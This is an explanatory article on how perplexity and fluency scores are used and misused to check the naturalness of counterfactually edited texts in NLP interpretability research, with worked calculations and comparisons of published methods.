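# Perplexity and fluency scores as checks on counterfactual text

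## Why edited texts are checked for naturalness

Researchers often test how a language model responds to one property of a text, such as the sentiment of a review or the gender of a job applicant, by editing the text to change only that property and comparing the model's two outputs. The edited version is called a counterfactual text. Editing tools sometimes leave broken sentences, which can also affect the model's output, so researchers commonly screen edited texts for naturalness before they trust the comparison. One common screen is perplexity, which is computed with a separate language model and is low when the text is easy to predict.

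A nine-word film review illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a classifier returns the probability that a review is positive. An editor can reverse the review's sentiment cleanly or clumsily, or scramble the original without changing its sentiment. The probabilities below are invented.

| Wording | Negative review | Positive review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "The plot was dull and the acting was wooden." 0.03 | "The plot was gripping and the acting was superb." 0.97 | 0.94 |
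| Garbled | "The plot was dull dull and wooden the acting of." 0.40 | "The plot was gripping gripping and superb the acting of." 0.71 | 0.31 |

Scrambling the original changes the output by 0.37 without changing the text's sentiment. Someone who has only the original and the garbled positive edit would measure a change of 0.68 and might wrongly attribute all of it to sentiment. That figure doesn't match the effect of sentiment in either row, and they would need the other two texts to work out how far off it is.

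### Counterfactual text and concept effect

Strictly, a counterfactual text is a text edited so that one chosen property, the concept, changes and the rest stays as it was. The studied model is the model whose predictions the researchers want to explain or test. The concept effect is the change in that model's prediction caused by changing the concept in its input. With *n* pairs, each made of an original text $x_i$ and its edited version $\tilde{x}_i$, researchers estimate the effect as an average difference:

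$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(\tilde{x}_i) - f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the output of the model being studied. For a classifier, this is usually a list of probabilities, one for each label, so the effect also has one entry per label.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a dataset for measuring how a concept affects a model's output. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews with one aspect of the meal changed (food, service, ambiance or noise), which gave 15,089 texts in all. Their toy example is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Making the waiter friendly raises the overall rating from four stars to five, and making the lobster terrible lowers it to two. These are ratings of the texts. A concept's effect on a model is the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions.

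Ideally, researchers would have the review that the same diner would have written after the same evening with a better waiter. No such review exists, so they use a crowdworker's rewrite instead. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore call human-written counterfactuals an imperfect proxy. They instead have a language model write both texts in each pair from an explicit causal model of how the text comes about, holding the template and the writer's persona fixed. The pairs then match by construction, but they are synthetic.

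If $x^*$ stands for the ideal counterfactual that nobody has, the measured difference for one pair splits in two:

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \left[f(x^*) - f(x)\right] + \left[f(\tilde{x}) - f(x^*)\right]$$

The left bracket is the effect of the concept on this text, and the right bracket is an artefact of the editing. Only their sum is observable, so screening for naturalness is an attempt to keep the artefact small without measuring it. A large sample does not solve the problem, because averaging cancels the artefact only when it pushes the output up about as often as down.

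In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how unintended changes made during an edit can push a score in one direction. They tested whether a reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human preferences, was affected by whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. They put typos into 30% of the words of the reviews that started with a vowel ("It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr") and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward for the quoted review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the two-point rise had come from the corrected spelling.

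In this case the edit made the text cleaner than the original. A screen that looks only for damaged text would let it through.

Reber and colleagues propose comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that GPT-4o has corrected the typos on both sides. As they added more typos, their estimate stayed near zero, while the ordinary comparison of original and rewrite drifted further from zero. They prove that the method is unbiased if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if those changes affect the reward additively, without interacting with the concept. The invented classifier above fails the second condition because it reacts less to sentiment when the wording is garbled.

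Changes in how a text is written can also matter outside such constructed cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage advice, compared language models' accuracy on patient cases before and after rewrites of tone or gender. It kept only cases where clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. On one measure, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when cases were rewritten in an uncertain tone.

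Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raise an objection to separating the two causes. They point out that for a single trained model, the output unambiguously changed because the input changed. To ask what the model would have returned had the edited text been familiar from training is to ask about a different model. They still think that unfamiliar inputs make an explanation less useful, because people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in that data, the output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Their paper concerns deleted and masked words, but the argument seems to apply to garbled edits too. A concept effect measured on scrambled reviews may be a real fact about the classifier and still be of little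 use to someone who wants to know how it treats sentiment.

### How researchers make the edits

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, reviewed 66 studies, most of which look for edits that change a classifier's label. The methods come down to five:

- **By hand.** An annotator rewrites the text while changing as little as possible, at a cost that one early project put at four to five minutes and about $0.80 for each text, checking included.
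- **By word substitution.** A program swaps the words that carry the concept for others, for instance antonyms from a dictionary database.
- **By masking and refilling.** A program blanks out the words that matter most to the prediction, and a language model fills the gaps to fit the desired label.
- **By optimisation against the classifier.** An algorithm adjusts the text generator step by step until the classifier's output moves to the target, with a penalty for straying from the original.
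- **By prompting a language model.** In the version that Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, describe, the prompt asks for a change to one concept and lists the related concepts that must stay fixed.

Each method can fail in a different way. An optimiser is rewarded for any string that changes the classifier's output, readable or not, so a penalty term has to discourage unreadable text. Refilling gets worse as the gaps get longer. Prompted models write fluently but, as the typo experiment showed, also make corrections they weren't asked to make.

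Some researchers have avoided editing text. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, judged the generation technology of the time too weak to produce counterfactual text, so they trained a second version of the language model whose internal representation leaves out the concept under study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that random word insertions and unconstrained edits by language models often drift from the natural data distribution, and it therefore picks real neighbouring examples from existing datasets. This works for tables, where one can count the features on which two records differ, but it is harder with free text because two real reviews rarely differ only in what they say about the waiter.

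### The checks and the assumption behind them

Researchers who do edit have three main checks:

- **Perplexity.** A scoring model, meaning a language model separate from the studied one, computes how predictable the edited text is, word by word.
- **A grammaticality classifier.** A model trained on people's judgements of acceptable and unacceptable sentences labels the edited text as one or the other.
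- **A human rating.** Readers grade the text for qualities such as readability, coherence and grammar.

Perplexity takes little compute, is repeatable, and is still widely used. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) calls it a commonly used measure of fluency. Fluency here means how well a text reads as grammatical, connected language, regardless of its content. *iFlip* (2026) computes perplexity with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Macro* (2026) uses the multilingual model mGPT because its edited texts are in several languages.

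Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, give the most direct reason for checking fluency when measuring a concept effect. Their method, usually written MiCE, masks and refills a text until the classifier changes its label. They want the result to be fluent so that changes in prediction are "not driven by inputs falling out of distribution of naturally occurring text". To measure fluency, they hide one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, record how badly the language model T5 guesses it, and average over the text. They then divide the edited text's average by the original's. A ratio of 1.0 means that the two texts are equally predictable to T5. The main version of MiCE averaged between 0.97 and 0.98 on their three datasets, and they conclude that the edits "fall in distribution of the original data".

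That conclusion depends on how Ross and colleagues define fluency, which is "how similarly distributed the edited output is to the original data". Under this definition, a good fluency score counts as evidence about distribution by stipulation. The studied models were classifiers built on RoBERTa, but T5 scored the edits, which a fine-tuned T5 of the same size had written. The classifiers' only connection to the score was that the original texts came from the datasets used to train and test them.

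Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, state a similar requirement for a different distribution. Their edited texts are used to test a model that is about to be deployed, and the texts "must come from a distribution that the test model is likely to see" in use. They measure this with GPT-2 perplexity. Their method, which steers a text generator towards a target label, scored better than all five competitors on both datasets, and they describe its output as fluent and plausible. A good average score evidently does not rule out incoherent texts, since one of their printed samples, edited from a complaint about a bad film, ends "It's a wonderful salute wives lenders acknowledge".

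### Three questions in one

Both papers reason as if three questions were one: whether the edited text reads naturally to a person, whether it is probable under some language model, and whether it is in distribution for the studied model, which roughly means that it resembles that model's training data. The answers often agree, since sentences like the garbled one in the opening table probably fail on all three counts. But the answers can differ, and the concept effect depends most directly on whether the text is in distribution for the studied model.

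Text with ordinary typing errors can be readable but improbable. People do write "smoe" for "some", so a reader would easily believe that a person had typed it, but a scoring model is likely to assign the misspelling a low probability. If a classifier was trained on unedited customer reviews, its training data probably included many such misspellings.

Ross and colleagues print an edit of a warm film review that originally ended with the score 7/10. MiCE changed only the score, to 4/10, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. Every sentence is still good English, and one changed digit can hardly affect a fluency score averaged over the whole review. But the combination is odd, because few people praise a film at length and then give it four out of ten. Whether the edited review is in distribution for the classifier depends on how often such combinations occurred in its training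 reviews, which can't be learned from reading the review or scoring it with T5. Ross and colleagues take the edit as a sign that the classifier relies on numerical scores, a reading that doesn't depend on the edit's fluency. They support it by showing that MiCE changes score tokens unusually often.

Depending on its training data, the studied model can also have fluent text out of distribution and unnatural text in distribution. Hase and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, for which any well-written sentence is out of distribution. They also tested the opposite case by training classifiers on ordinary texts together with copies from which they had removed between half and 95% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the classifiers became much more robust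 to inputs with most of their words missing. Those fragments would seem unnatural to any reader, yet they are in distribution for a classifier trained this way, though not for one trained only on whole texts. GPT-2 perplexity doesn't reflect this difference, because a fragment gets the same score whichever classifier is being studied.

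## How perplexity is computed and turned into a pass mark

A scoring model such as GPT-2 splits a text into tokens and computes, from left to right, how probable each token is given the ones before it. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number for the whole text. Researchers who use perplexity to screen edits also need a rule for when it is too high, and the choice of rule can change whether an edit passes.

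### From token probabilities to perplexity

Suppose a text has five tokens and the scoring model gives them the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability: −1.61, −2.30, −0.69, −3.00 and −0.92.
2. Add them up. The sum, −8.52, is the log-probability of the text. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the model gives the whole text a probability of 0.0002.
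3. Divide by the number of tokens and drop the minus sign. The result, 1.70, is the average loss per token.
4. Raise *e* to that power, which gives a perplexity of 5.5.

As a formula, for a text $x$ with tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5.5 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 5.5 equally likely options. The formula divides by *n* because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, but the division doesn't remove all effects of length.

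Suppose an editor replaces the fourth token with one that has a probability of only 0.001, and the other four probabilities stay the same. The log-probability falls by 3.91 to −12.43, and the perplexity rises to 12.0. The perplexity ratio, which is the edited text's perplexity divided by the original's, is 2.19. This is the fifth root of fifty, because one of the five tokens has become fifty times less probable.

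The example leaves out the effect of an edit on the probabilities of later tokens, which have the edited word as part of their context. If someone changes "A dog is" to "Three dogs is", the new words are not unlikely in themselves, but they make "is" unlikely.

### Scores from masked models

GPT-2 can use only the words to the left of a token. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides, which means that nobody can get the probability of a text from them by multiplying token probabilities in order. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides one token at a time, as MiCE's fluency score does, and adds up the log-probabilities of the true tokens given all the others:

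$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{all other tokens of } x)$$

Dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, changing the sign and taking the exponential, as before, gives a pseudo-perplexity. The model also uses each token to predict its neighbours, so this score doesn't correspond to any probability that the model assigns to the text.

Salazar and colleagues show what difference this makes with the phrase "San Francisco". GPT-2 gives "San" a log-probability of −7.749 and "Francisco" −0.944, while RoBERTa gives them −0.006 and −1.000. Both models thus give "Francisco" a probability of a little under 40%. But GPT-2 gives "San" a probability of only about 1 in 2,300, because few texts begin with it, whereas RoBERTa can use "Francisco" to predict it almost with certainty. The phrase therefore has a perplexity of 77 under GPT-2 and a pseudo-perplexity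 of 1.7 under RoBERTa.

Salazar and colleagues conclude that the masked score mostly reflects how well the words fit together, while the ordinary score also penalises a text for starting with something uncommon. They tested both scores on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, that mostly differ in a single word. GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 82.6% of pairs. The best masked model did so 3.9 percentage points more often, and people choose the acceptable sentence in 88.6% of pairs. In one pair, GPT-2 gave "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill has resembled those photographs" a higher score than the version with "have". BERT, which also uses the words after the verb, gave the version with "have" the higher score.

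Masked scoring is slow because every token needs its own pass through the model. Ross and colleagues report that scoring MiCE's edits this way added about 16.5 seconds per film review of around 230 tokens.

It also scores words poorly when the tokenizer splits them into pieces, because if only one piece is hidden, the model can guess it from the others. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the original method inflates the scores of words missing from the model's vocabulary. Their version also hides the pieces of the word to the right of the one being scored. It worked better than both the original method and hiding the whole word at once. The choice of version changed results even on BLiMP, where the two sentences of a pair are nearly identical. In screening edits, the original method could give too high a score to a rare or misspelt word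 that an editor has added.

### Choices that change the number

A perplexity means little without the name of the scoring model. On the unacceptable BLiMP sentences, the base-size BERT had a pseudo-perplexity of 111 and the base-size RoBERTa 214, although RoBERTa is more accurate at picking out the acceptable sentence. The tokenizer can cause much of such a gap. If a second tokenizer cut the five-token example into eight pieces and the text kept its total probability of 0.0002, the perplexity would drop from 5.5 to 2.9 with no change in the words. Salazar and colleagues therefore warn against comparing pseudo-perplexities across models with different vocabularies. They suggest dividing by the number of words instead of tokens to reduce the problem. When they did this on a collection of speech transcripts, RoBERTa scored lower than BERT.

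A larger scoring model can also produce higher scores on some sentences. Large BERT had a pseudo-perplexity of 128 on the unacceptable sentences, compared with 111 for base BERT. For base BERT, the unacceptable sentences scored 1.88 times as high as the acceptable ones, and Salazar and colleagues found that this ratio tends to rise with a model's accuracy. So a limit tuned on a weak scoring model may be too strict with a better one.

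Context lowers perplexity. GPT-2's average loss on a token in speech transcripts falls as the number of preceding tokens grows, steeply at first. A sentence from the middle of a review will usually have a higher perplexity on its own than it would after the sentences that precede it.

The first token is an extreme case because it has no context. GPT-2 can score it only if the software puts a special start marker in front of the text. Without the marker, many programs leave the first token out of the average. Leaving it out would change the perplexity of "San Francisco" from 77 to 2.6, but it makes hardly any difference in a long review.

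How the text is prepared can also affect the score. Salazar and colleagues noticed that a case-sensitive version of BERT had a spike in its loss at the first word of each transcript, because the transcripts were all in lower case. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) lowercased all their sentences before editing them, then scored the edits with GPT-2, which is also case-sensitive. The lowercasing alone may have raised their perplexities.

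Finally, the perplexities of many texts can be combined into one figure in several ways. Suppose five edited texts of equal length have perplexities of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 900. Their mean is 208 and their median is 40. Pooling all the tokens before taking the exponential, as in Salazar and colleagues' formula for a whole collection, gives 64. McAleese and Keane report the median to limit the influence of outliers. This makes sense for comparing typical output, but the median doesn't measure how bad the worst edits are. A method that ruins four texts in ten can still have a good median, and the ruined texts would still be included in the estimate of the concept effect.

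### Rules for accepting an edit

In the worked example, perplexity rose from 5.5 to 12.0, and the text passes two of the four common kinds of rule and fails the other two. The limits of 20 and 2 in the table are invented, and the limit of 10 comes from published work.

| Rule | An edit passes if | The example edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | its perplexity is at most 20 | 12.0: passes |
| Perplexity ratio | its perplexity is at most 2 times the original's | 2.19: fails |
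| Limit on the fall | its log-probability is at most 10 below the original's | 3.91 lower: passes |
| No fall | it is at least as probable as the original | 3.91 lower: fails |

**A fixed ceiling** needs only the edited text. It assumes that acceptable texts have roughly the same perplexity whatever they are about, an assumption that can fail badly, as McAleese and Keane's results show. One of their five editing methods, HotFlip, swaps in whichever words most affect the classifier, regardless of readability. Its edits had a median GPT-2 perplexity of 653 on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and 132 on QNLI, where each text is a question paired with a sentence that may answer it. Two other methods, which prompted GPT-4-Turbo for the edits, had medians of 277 and 312 on SST-2. A ceiling of 150 would accept the typical HotFlip edit on QNLI and reject the typical GPT-4-Turbo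 edit on SST-2.

**A ratio to the original** avoids this by measuring each edit against its own starting point. Suppose the second token of the worked example, which the edit doesn't touch, had been a rare name with a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1. The original's perplexity would be 21.9 and the edited version's 47.8. Both would exceed the ceiling of 20, but the ratio would still be 2.19, because the rare name adds the same amount to both average losses and so cancels out. The cancellation is exact only if the two texts have the same number of tokens and the edit doesn't affect how predictable the name is. The original must also be good enough to serve as the standard, because a poor edit can have a good ratio if the original is full of typing errors.

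MiCE's fluency score is also a ratio, but Ross and colleagues compare the average losses directly, without taking the exponential. With the losses from the worked example (setting aside that those come from a left-to-right model), the loss ratio is 2.49 / 1.70 = 1.46, while the perplexity ratio is 2.19. The loss ratio doesn't fully cancel the original's difficulty. With the rare name in place, the loss ratio falls to 1.25 although the edit does the same damage, so edits of difficult texts would meet a fixed pass mark more easily on this scale.

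Ross and colleagues treat 1.0 as a target and don't reject individual edits that miss it. They report averages, in which a clumsy edit at 1.2 and an over-smooth one at 0.8 would cancel out. These averages varied little, from 0.93 to 0.98 across all datasets and versions of their method, even when they chose the training gaps at random or didn't train the editor at all. Because the averages are all below 1, the edited texts were slightly easier to predict than the originals, which can be a warning sign.

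*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) sets **a limit on the fall in log-probability**. Its editor is GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences. Users can specify the type of change, such as a negation, and where it should go, but some combinations produce nonsense. To filter this out, the researchers score the sentence before and after the edit with the original GPT-2. They discard the edit if the log-probability falls by more than 10 points, over either the whole sentence or the edited parts.

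If these are natural logarithms, the limit is generous, because a fall of 10 makes the edited sentence about 22,000 times less probable than the original. In the worked example, the fourth token's probability could drop from 0.05 to about 0.000002 before the edit failed. As with the perplexity ratio, whatever the two versions have in common cancels out. But the rule uses the sum of the log-probabilities, so the limit is the same for a sentence of five tokens and one of fifty, whereas a perplexity ratio averages the fall over all the tokens.

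Applying the rule to the whole sentence and to the edited part catches different faults. In "Three dogs is embraced by the woman", the edited words are fine from left to right, so scoring them alone would miss the mismatch with "is", which the whole-sentence score includes. But the whole-sentence score can miss an improbable insertion if later words happen to become more predictable. The score of the edited part catches it because it excludes those later words.

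Wu and colleagues chose the limit for work in which people check the edits afterwards. Crowdworkers judged that a native speaker was likely to have written 76% to 86% of the edited sentences, depending on the dataset. Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for fully automatic use, but it may reject edits that are fluent but surprising, which leaves a less varied set.

**Allowing no fall in probability** is the strictest version of the same rule, and some research on hate-speech classifiers has used it. It also cancels out the difficulty that the original and the edited text share. But it assumes that a good edit never has to make a text less probable, which is doubtful when the edit mentions something people write about less often than what it replaced. It also gives no protection when the original is itself improbable. For example, the GPT-4o rewrite that silently corrected an original's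 typing errors would probably pass easily.

Edited text can also be compared with a baseline other than the unedited original. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a technique that turns a biography into a list of numbers, edits the numbers to change a concept, and converts them back into text. The conversion alters the wording even without an edit, so the paper reports perplexity for the original biographies, biographies converted back without an edit, and edited biographies. Those converted back without an edit had consistently lower perplexity than the originals, and the edited ones had only slightly higher perplexity than those. Comparing the edited biographies with the originals alone would mix the effect of the edit with a general simplification of the text. The second baseline separates the two, much as rewriting a text twice did in the typo experiment.

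### Which scoring models researchers use

GPT-2 is the most common choice of language model for scoring fluency. Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey lists how each method's developers measured fluency. Of the fourteen entries that include a language model score, ten used GPT-2, two used GPT-J (a larger model from 2021), one used T5 and one used another model. Many other entries list only human ratings or no fluency measure.

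The survey also warns that the comparisons are often unfair. Some methods discard edits with poor GPT-2 scores before evaluation, and these methods tend to score better on fluency than methods without such a filter. If GPT-2 also computes the final score, part of the advantage is automatic, because the filter has already removed the edits that GPT-2 scores poorly.

McAleese and Keane's comparison is a good example of how researchers use the measure. They took 1,000 texts from each dataset, had the five methods edit them to change the output of a BERT classifier, and scored the results with GPT-2:

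| Method | Median perplexity, SST-2 | Median perplexity, QNLI | Classifier's label changed, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 653 | 132 | 63% |
| CLOSS | 489 | 102 | 96% |
| Polyjuice | 139 | 80 | 35% |
| FIZLE-naive (GPT-4-Turbo) | 277 | 69 | 88% |
| FIZLE-guided (GPT-4-Turbo) | 312 | 80 | 85% |

Both columns fit their conclusion that the methods based on generative language models (the last three rows) write more natural text than the word-swapping methods. The ranking of individual methods is less certain. Polyjuice has by far the lowest perplexity on SST-2, but its edits there were also the least similar to the originals, and McAleese and Keane attribute the low perplexity to this heavier rewriting. On QNLI, Polyjuice often returned only a question, and a program had to add the missing sentence from the original. If GPT-2 scored the completed pair, which seems likely, Polyjuice's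 perplexity of 80 partly reflects text copied from the original.

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) still uses GPT-2 to score fluency. Its method, *iFlip*, has a language model revise an edit repeatedly until the classifier changes its label. The three editing models have 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters, far more than the GPT-2 versions Salazar and colleagues tested, which had 117 and 345 million. The user study asked about completeness, satisfaction and feasibility but not fluency, so the evidence on fluency comes from GPT-2.

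The ranking in their results also depends on the dataset. With the smallest editing model, the version of iFlip that combines several kinds of feedback had the lowest perplexity of ten methods on film reviews (32.5) but only the eighth lowest on news articles (55.2). Neither this paper's main results nor McAleese and Keane's include the perplexity of the unedited texts, so readers can't calculate the ratio between edited and unedited perplexity or tell how much of a difference between datasets existed before editing.

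Both comparisons use a single scoring model, and a newer one might rank the methods differently. The large gaps, such as the one between HotFlip and the GPT-4-Turbo edits on SST-2, would probably remain with a different scorer. The small gaps are harder to trust. With the 70-billion-parameter editor, the seven versions of iFlip all score between 34.3 and 36.9 on film reviews, and BERT and GPT-2 can disagree even about which of two nearly identical sentences is acceptable.

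## How length, repetition, punctuation and rare words distort the score

Even with the same scoring model and pass mark, perplexity depends on features of a text that have little to do with how well it reads. Short texts tend to score worse than long ones, repetitive text scores better than varied text, and a missing full stop or an unusual name can change the score a lot.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (a PLM is a pretrained language model), tested perplexity on text that was already good. They used the test portion of WikiText-2, which is drawn from Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured". They dropped texts under three words, which left 2,786 texts of 3 to 481 tokens, averaging 87, and scored these with the large version of GPT-2. If perplexity measured quality, the texts should all have scored about the same, and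 damaging them should have raised their scores.

### Short texts score worse

Most texts under 25 tokens long had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Longer texts scored lower, and the scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

Part of this gap probably comes from the content of the short texts rather than their length. The samples in the paper include a section heading wrapped in equals signs, with a perplexity of 953, and a list entry for a guitarist, with 711. Neither is a sentence, which may make them harder to predict.

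Wang and colleagues also split texts in two, which avoids this problem because the words stay the same. One sentence, on when the Great Fire of Rome broke out, has a perplexity of 62.8, and the next, on where it started, has 65.7. Scored together, they have a perplexity of 31.9. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the second sentence doesn't affect the probabilities of the first sentence's tokens, and all of the improvement must come from the second. The two are equally long by the paper's count, so the second sentence's perplexity in context is about 16, a quarter of its score alone.

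Length may help explain why HotFlip's edits scored so much higher on the short sentences of SST-2 than on the longer texts of QNLI. An edit that shortens a text can also raise its perplexity without making it less fluent.

### Long texts hide local faults

Averaging over tokens causes a different problem in long texts. Suppose an edit makes one token *c* times less probable and leaves the rest alone. The total log-probability falls by log *c*, so the average loss rises by log *c* divided by the number of tokens, *n*. Taking the exponential gives the perplexity ratio:

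$$\frac{\text{PPL}(\tilde{x})}{\text{PPL}(x)} = \exp\left(\frac{\log c}{n}\right) = c^{1/n}$$

The 50-fold drop in the earlier five-token example gave a ratio of 2.19. In a 200-token text, the same drop would barely raise the ratio above 1. The last column of the table below gives the largest drop in one token's probability that would keep the ratio within a limit of 1.2.

| Tokens in the text | Perplexity ratio after a 50-fold drop in one token's probability | Largest drop that a limit of 1.2 allows |
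|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.19 | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 1.48 | 6-fold |
| 20 | 1.22 | 38-fold |
| 50 | 1.08 | 9,100-fold |
| 200 | 1.02 | 7 × 10¹⁵-fold |

No single threshold works for both the shortest and longest texts in this table. At five tokens, a limit of 1.2 rejects a word that is only three times less probable than the one it replaces, a change that many good edits will make. At 200 tokens, the same limit accepts nine separate faults that each make a word 50 times less probable. A fixed ceiling is no better, because it rejects good short texts for being short and still misses a broken phrase in a long one.

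In a film review of around 230 tokens, like those MiCE edited, making one word 50 times less probable raises perplexity by less than 2%. A good average fluency score is therefore weak evidence that no edit damaged the text locally. The classifier being studied may still respond strongly to one odd word, even in a long review, and HotFlip exploits this.

The formula holds only if the other tokens keep their probabilities and the text keeps its length. Real edits usually change both, but dividing by *n* still dilutes the effect of any local fault on the score.

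### Scoring only the edited words

The obvious remedy is to average over the edited words and leave the untouched ones out. If the edit covers *m* tokens, the score is

$$\text{span loss} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{edit}} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The scoring model still uses everything to the left of the edit as context, but those tokens no longer count towards the average. A one-word replacement that is 50 times less probable than the original word now gives a ratio of 50 whether the review has five tokens or 200. Polyjuice's filter includes both this kind of check and a whole-sentence check.

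Linguists use similar scores to test language models on grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, scored a rare construction given the words before it and ignored whatever followed. They compared the well-formed version with four corrupted ones and counted a success only if the well-formed version scored better than all four. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) scores a whole sentence given the one before it, to test whether a model can distinguish a sensible continuation from one that doesn't fit.

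Span scoring has gaps of its own:

- It misses damage to later words, as in the "Three dogs" example. Including a few tokens after the edit would catch many of these cases.
- A deletion leaves no edited tokens to score, so the score has to come from the words on either side of the cut.
- An insertion has no original words to compare with, so a ratio isn't available and the researcher needs some other standard.

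A score for the edited span alone also needs a different threshold from whole-text perplexity. An edit that turns a bad waiter into a good one may replace the most predictable word in the sentence with a less predictable one, and the difference will look large because the score doesn't average in the unchanged words. Span scores are better for comparing several edits of the same passage than for checking against a limit set for whole-text perplexity.

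### Repetition lowers perplexity

Wang and colleagues next copied the last few tokens of each text and added them to the end one or more times. This almost always makes a text worse to read. The table shows some of their results.

| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 88 | 25% |
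| Last 5 | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| Last 5 | 3 | 22 | 0.9% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 3 | 14 | 0% |

Adding three extra copies of the last ten tokens lowered the perplexity of every text. It also lengthened the texts from 87 tokens to 114 on average, but length alone is unlikely to have had nearly so large an effect. The main cause is that language models learn to give high probability to the continuation of a pattern. For example, a hypothetical ten-token sentence with a log-probability of −40 has a perplexity of 55. If someone repeats the sentence and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the total log-probability falls by only about 1. That total is now averaged over 20 tokens, so the perplexity drops to 7.8.

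When Wang and colleagues doubled only the last token, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts. A screen therefore has some chance of catching a single repeated word, such as "dull dull" in the garbled review from the beginning, but far less chance of catching a text that keeps repeating itself.

The problem extends beyond GPT-2. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered the internal activations of four language models to make them mention topics such as yoga or coffee. When the changes were too strong, the output repeated itself, as in "I was initially initially initially initially". They had Llama 3.1 8B, a much newer model than GPT-2, grade the outputs for coherence, and also used it to compute perplexity. When they checked the grades against human ratings, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the text.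 Perplexity didn't follow the grades. Bhalla and colleagues suspected that highly repetitive text was the cause, and they set the perplexity results aside as not particularly meaningful. They didn't test that explanation separately, but Wang and colleagues' experiment supports it.

A loop passes a ceiling on perplexity. It also passes an upper limit on the perplexity ratio, because the ratio in the invented example is 0.14, and Polyjuice's limit on the fall in total log-probability, because the total falls by only about 1. A rule that allows no fall in the total would reject the loop, since every added token lowers the total a little, but it would also reject most edits that make a text longer for the same reason.

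A lower limit on the ratio would flag the extreme cases, though a short loop in a long review might not lower the ratio enough. Counting repeated word sequences is more direct, and Wang and colleagues suggest penalising them.

### Punctuation, and what a few texts do to an average

Removing only the last punctuation mark of each text raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Wang and colleagues point out that most readers would barely notice a missing full stop, and that the score changes most in short texts.

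The size of the average effect is hard to trust, however. In the repetition experiment, the unedited texts had a mean perplexity of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546. Perplexity can't go below 1, so a spread that wide means a few texts have very high scores. The standard error of the mean is about 67, so another sample of 2,786 texts could plausibly have averaged 300 or 500. The punctuation experiment has the same problem, with standard deviations of 1,009 before removing the last mark and 2,196 after.

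A single text can noticeably raise the mean perplexity of a large set. When Wang and colleagues removed the brackets and dashes from the guitarist's list entry, its perplexity rose from 711 to 50,442. In a set of about 2,800 texts, that entry alone would add 18 to the mean.

The two experiments also start from different averages, 412 and 169. Wang and colleagues explain that they applied the length filter only in the repetition experiment. That doesn't fully account for the difference, because including very short texts should have lowered the average length, but it was 102 tokens without the filter and 87 with it. The averages are therefore comparable only within each experiment.

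Average perplexity can even improve when most texts score worse. Adding one extra copy of the last token lowered the mean from 412 to 235, although most texts' scores rose. The mean presumably fell because the few texts with huge scores improved a great deal.

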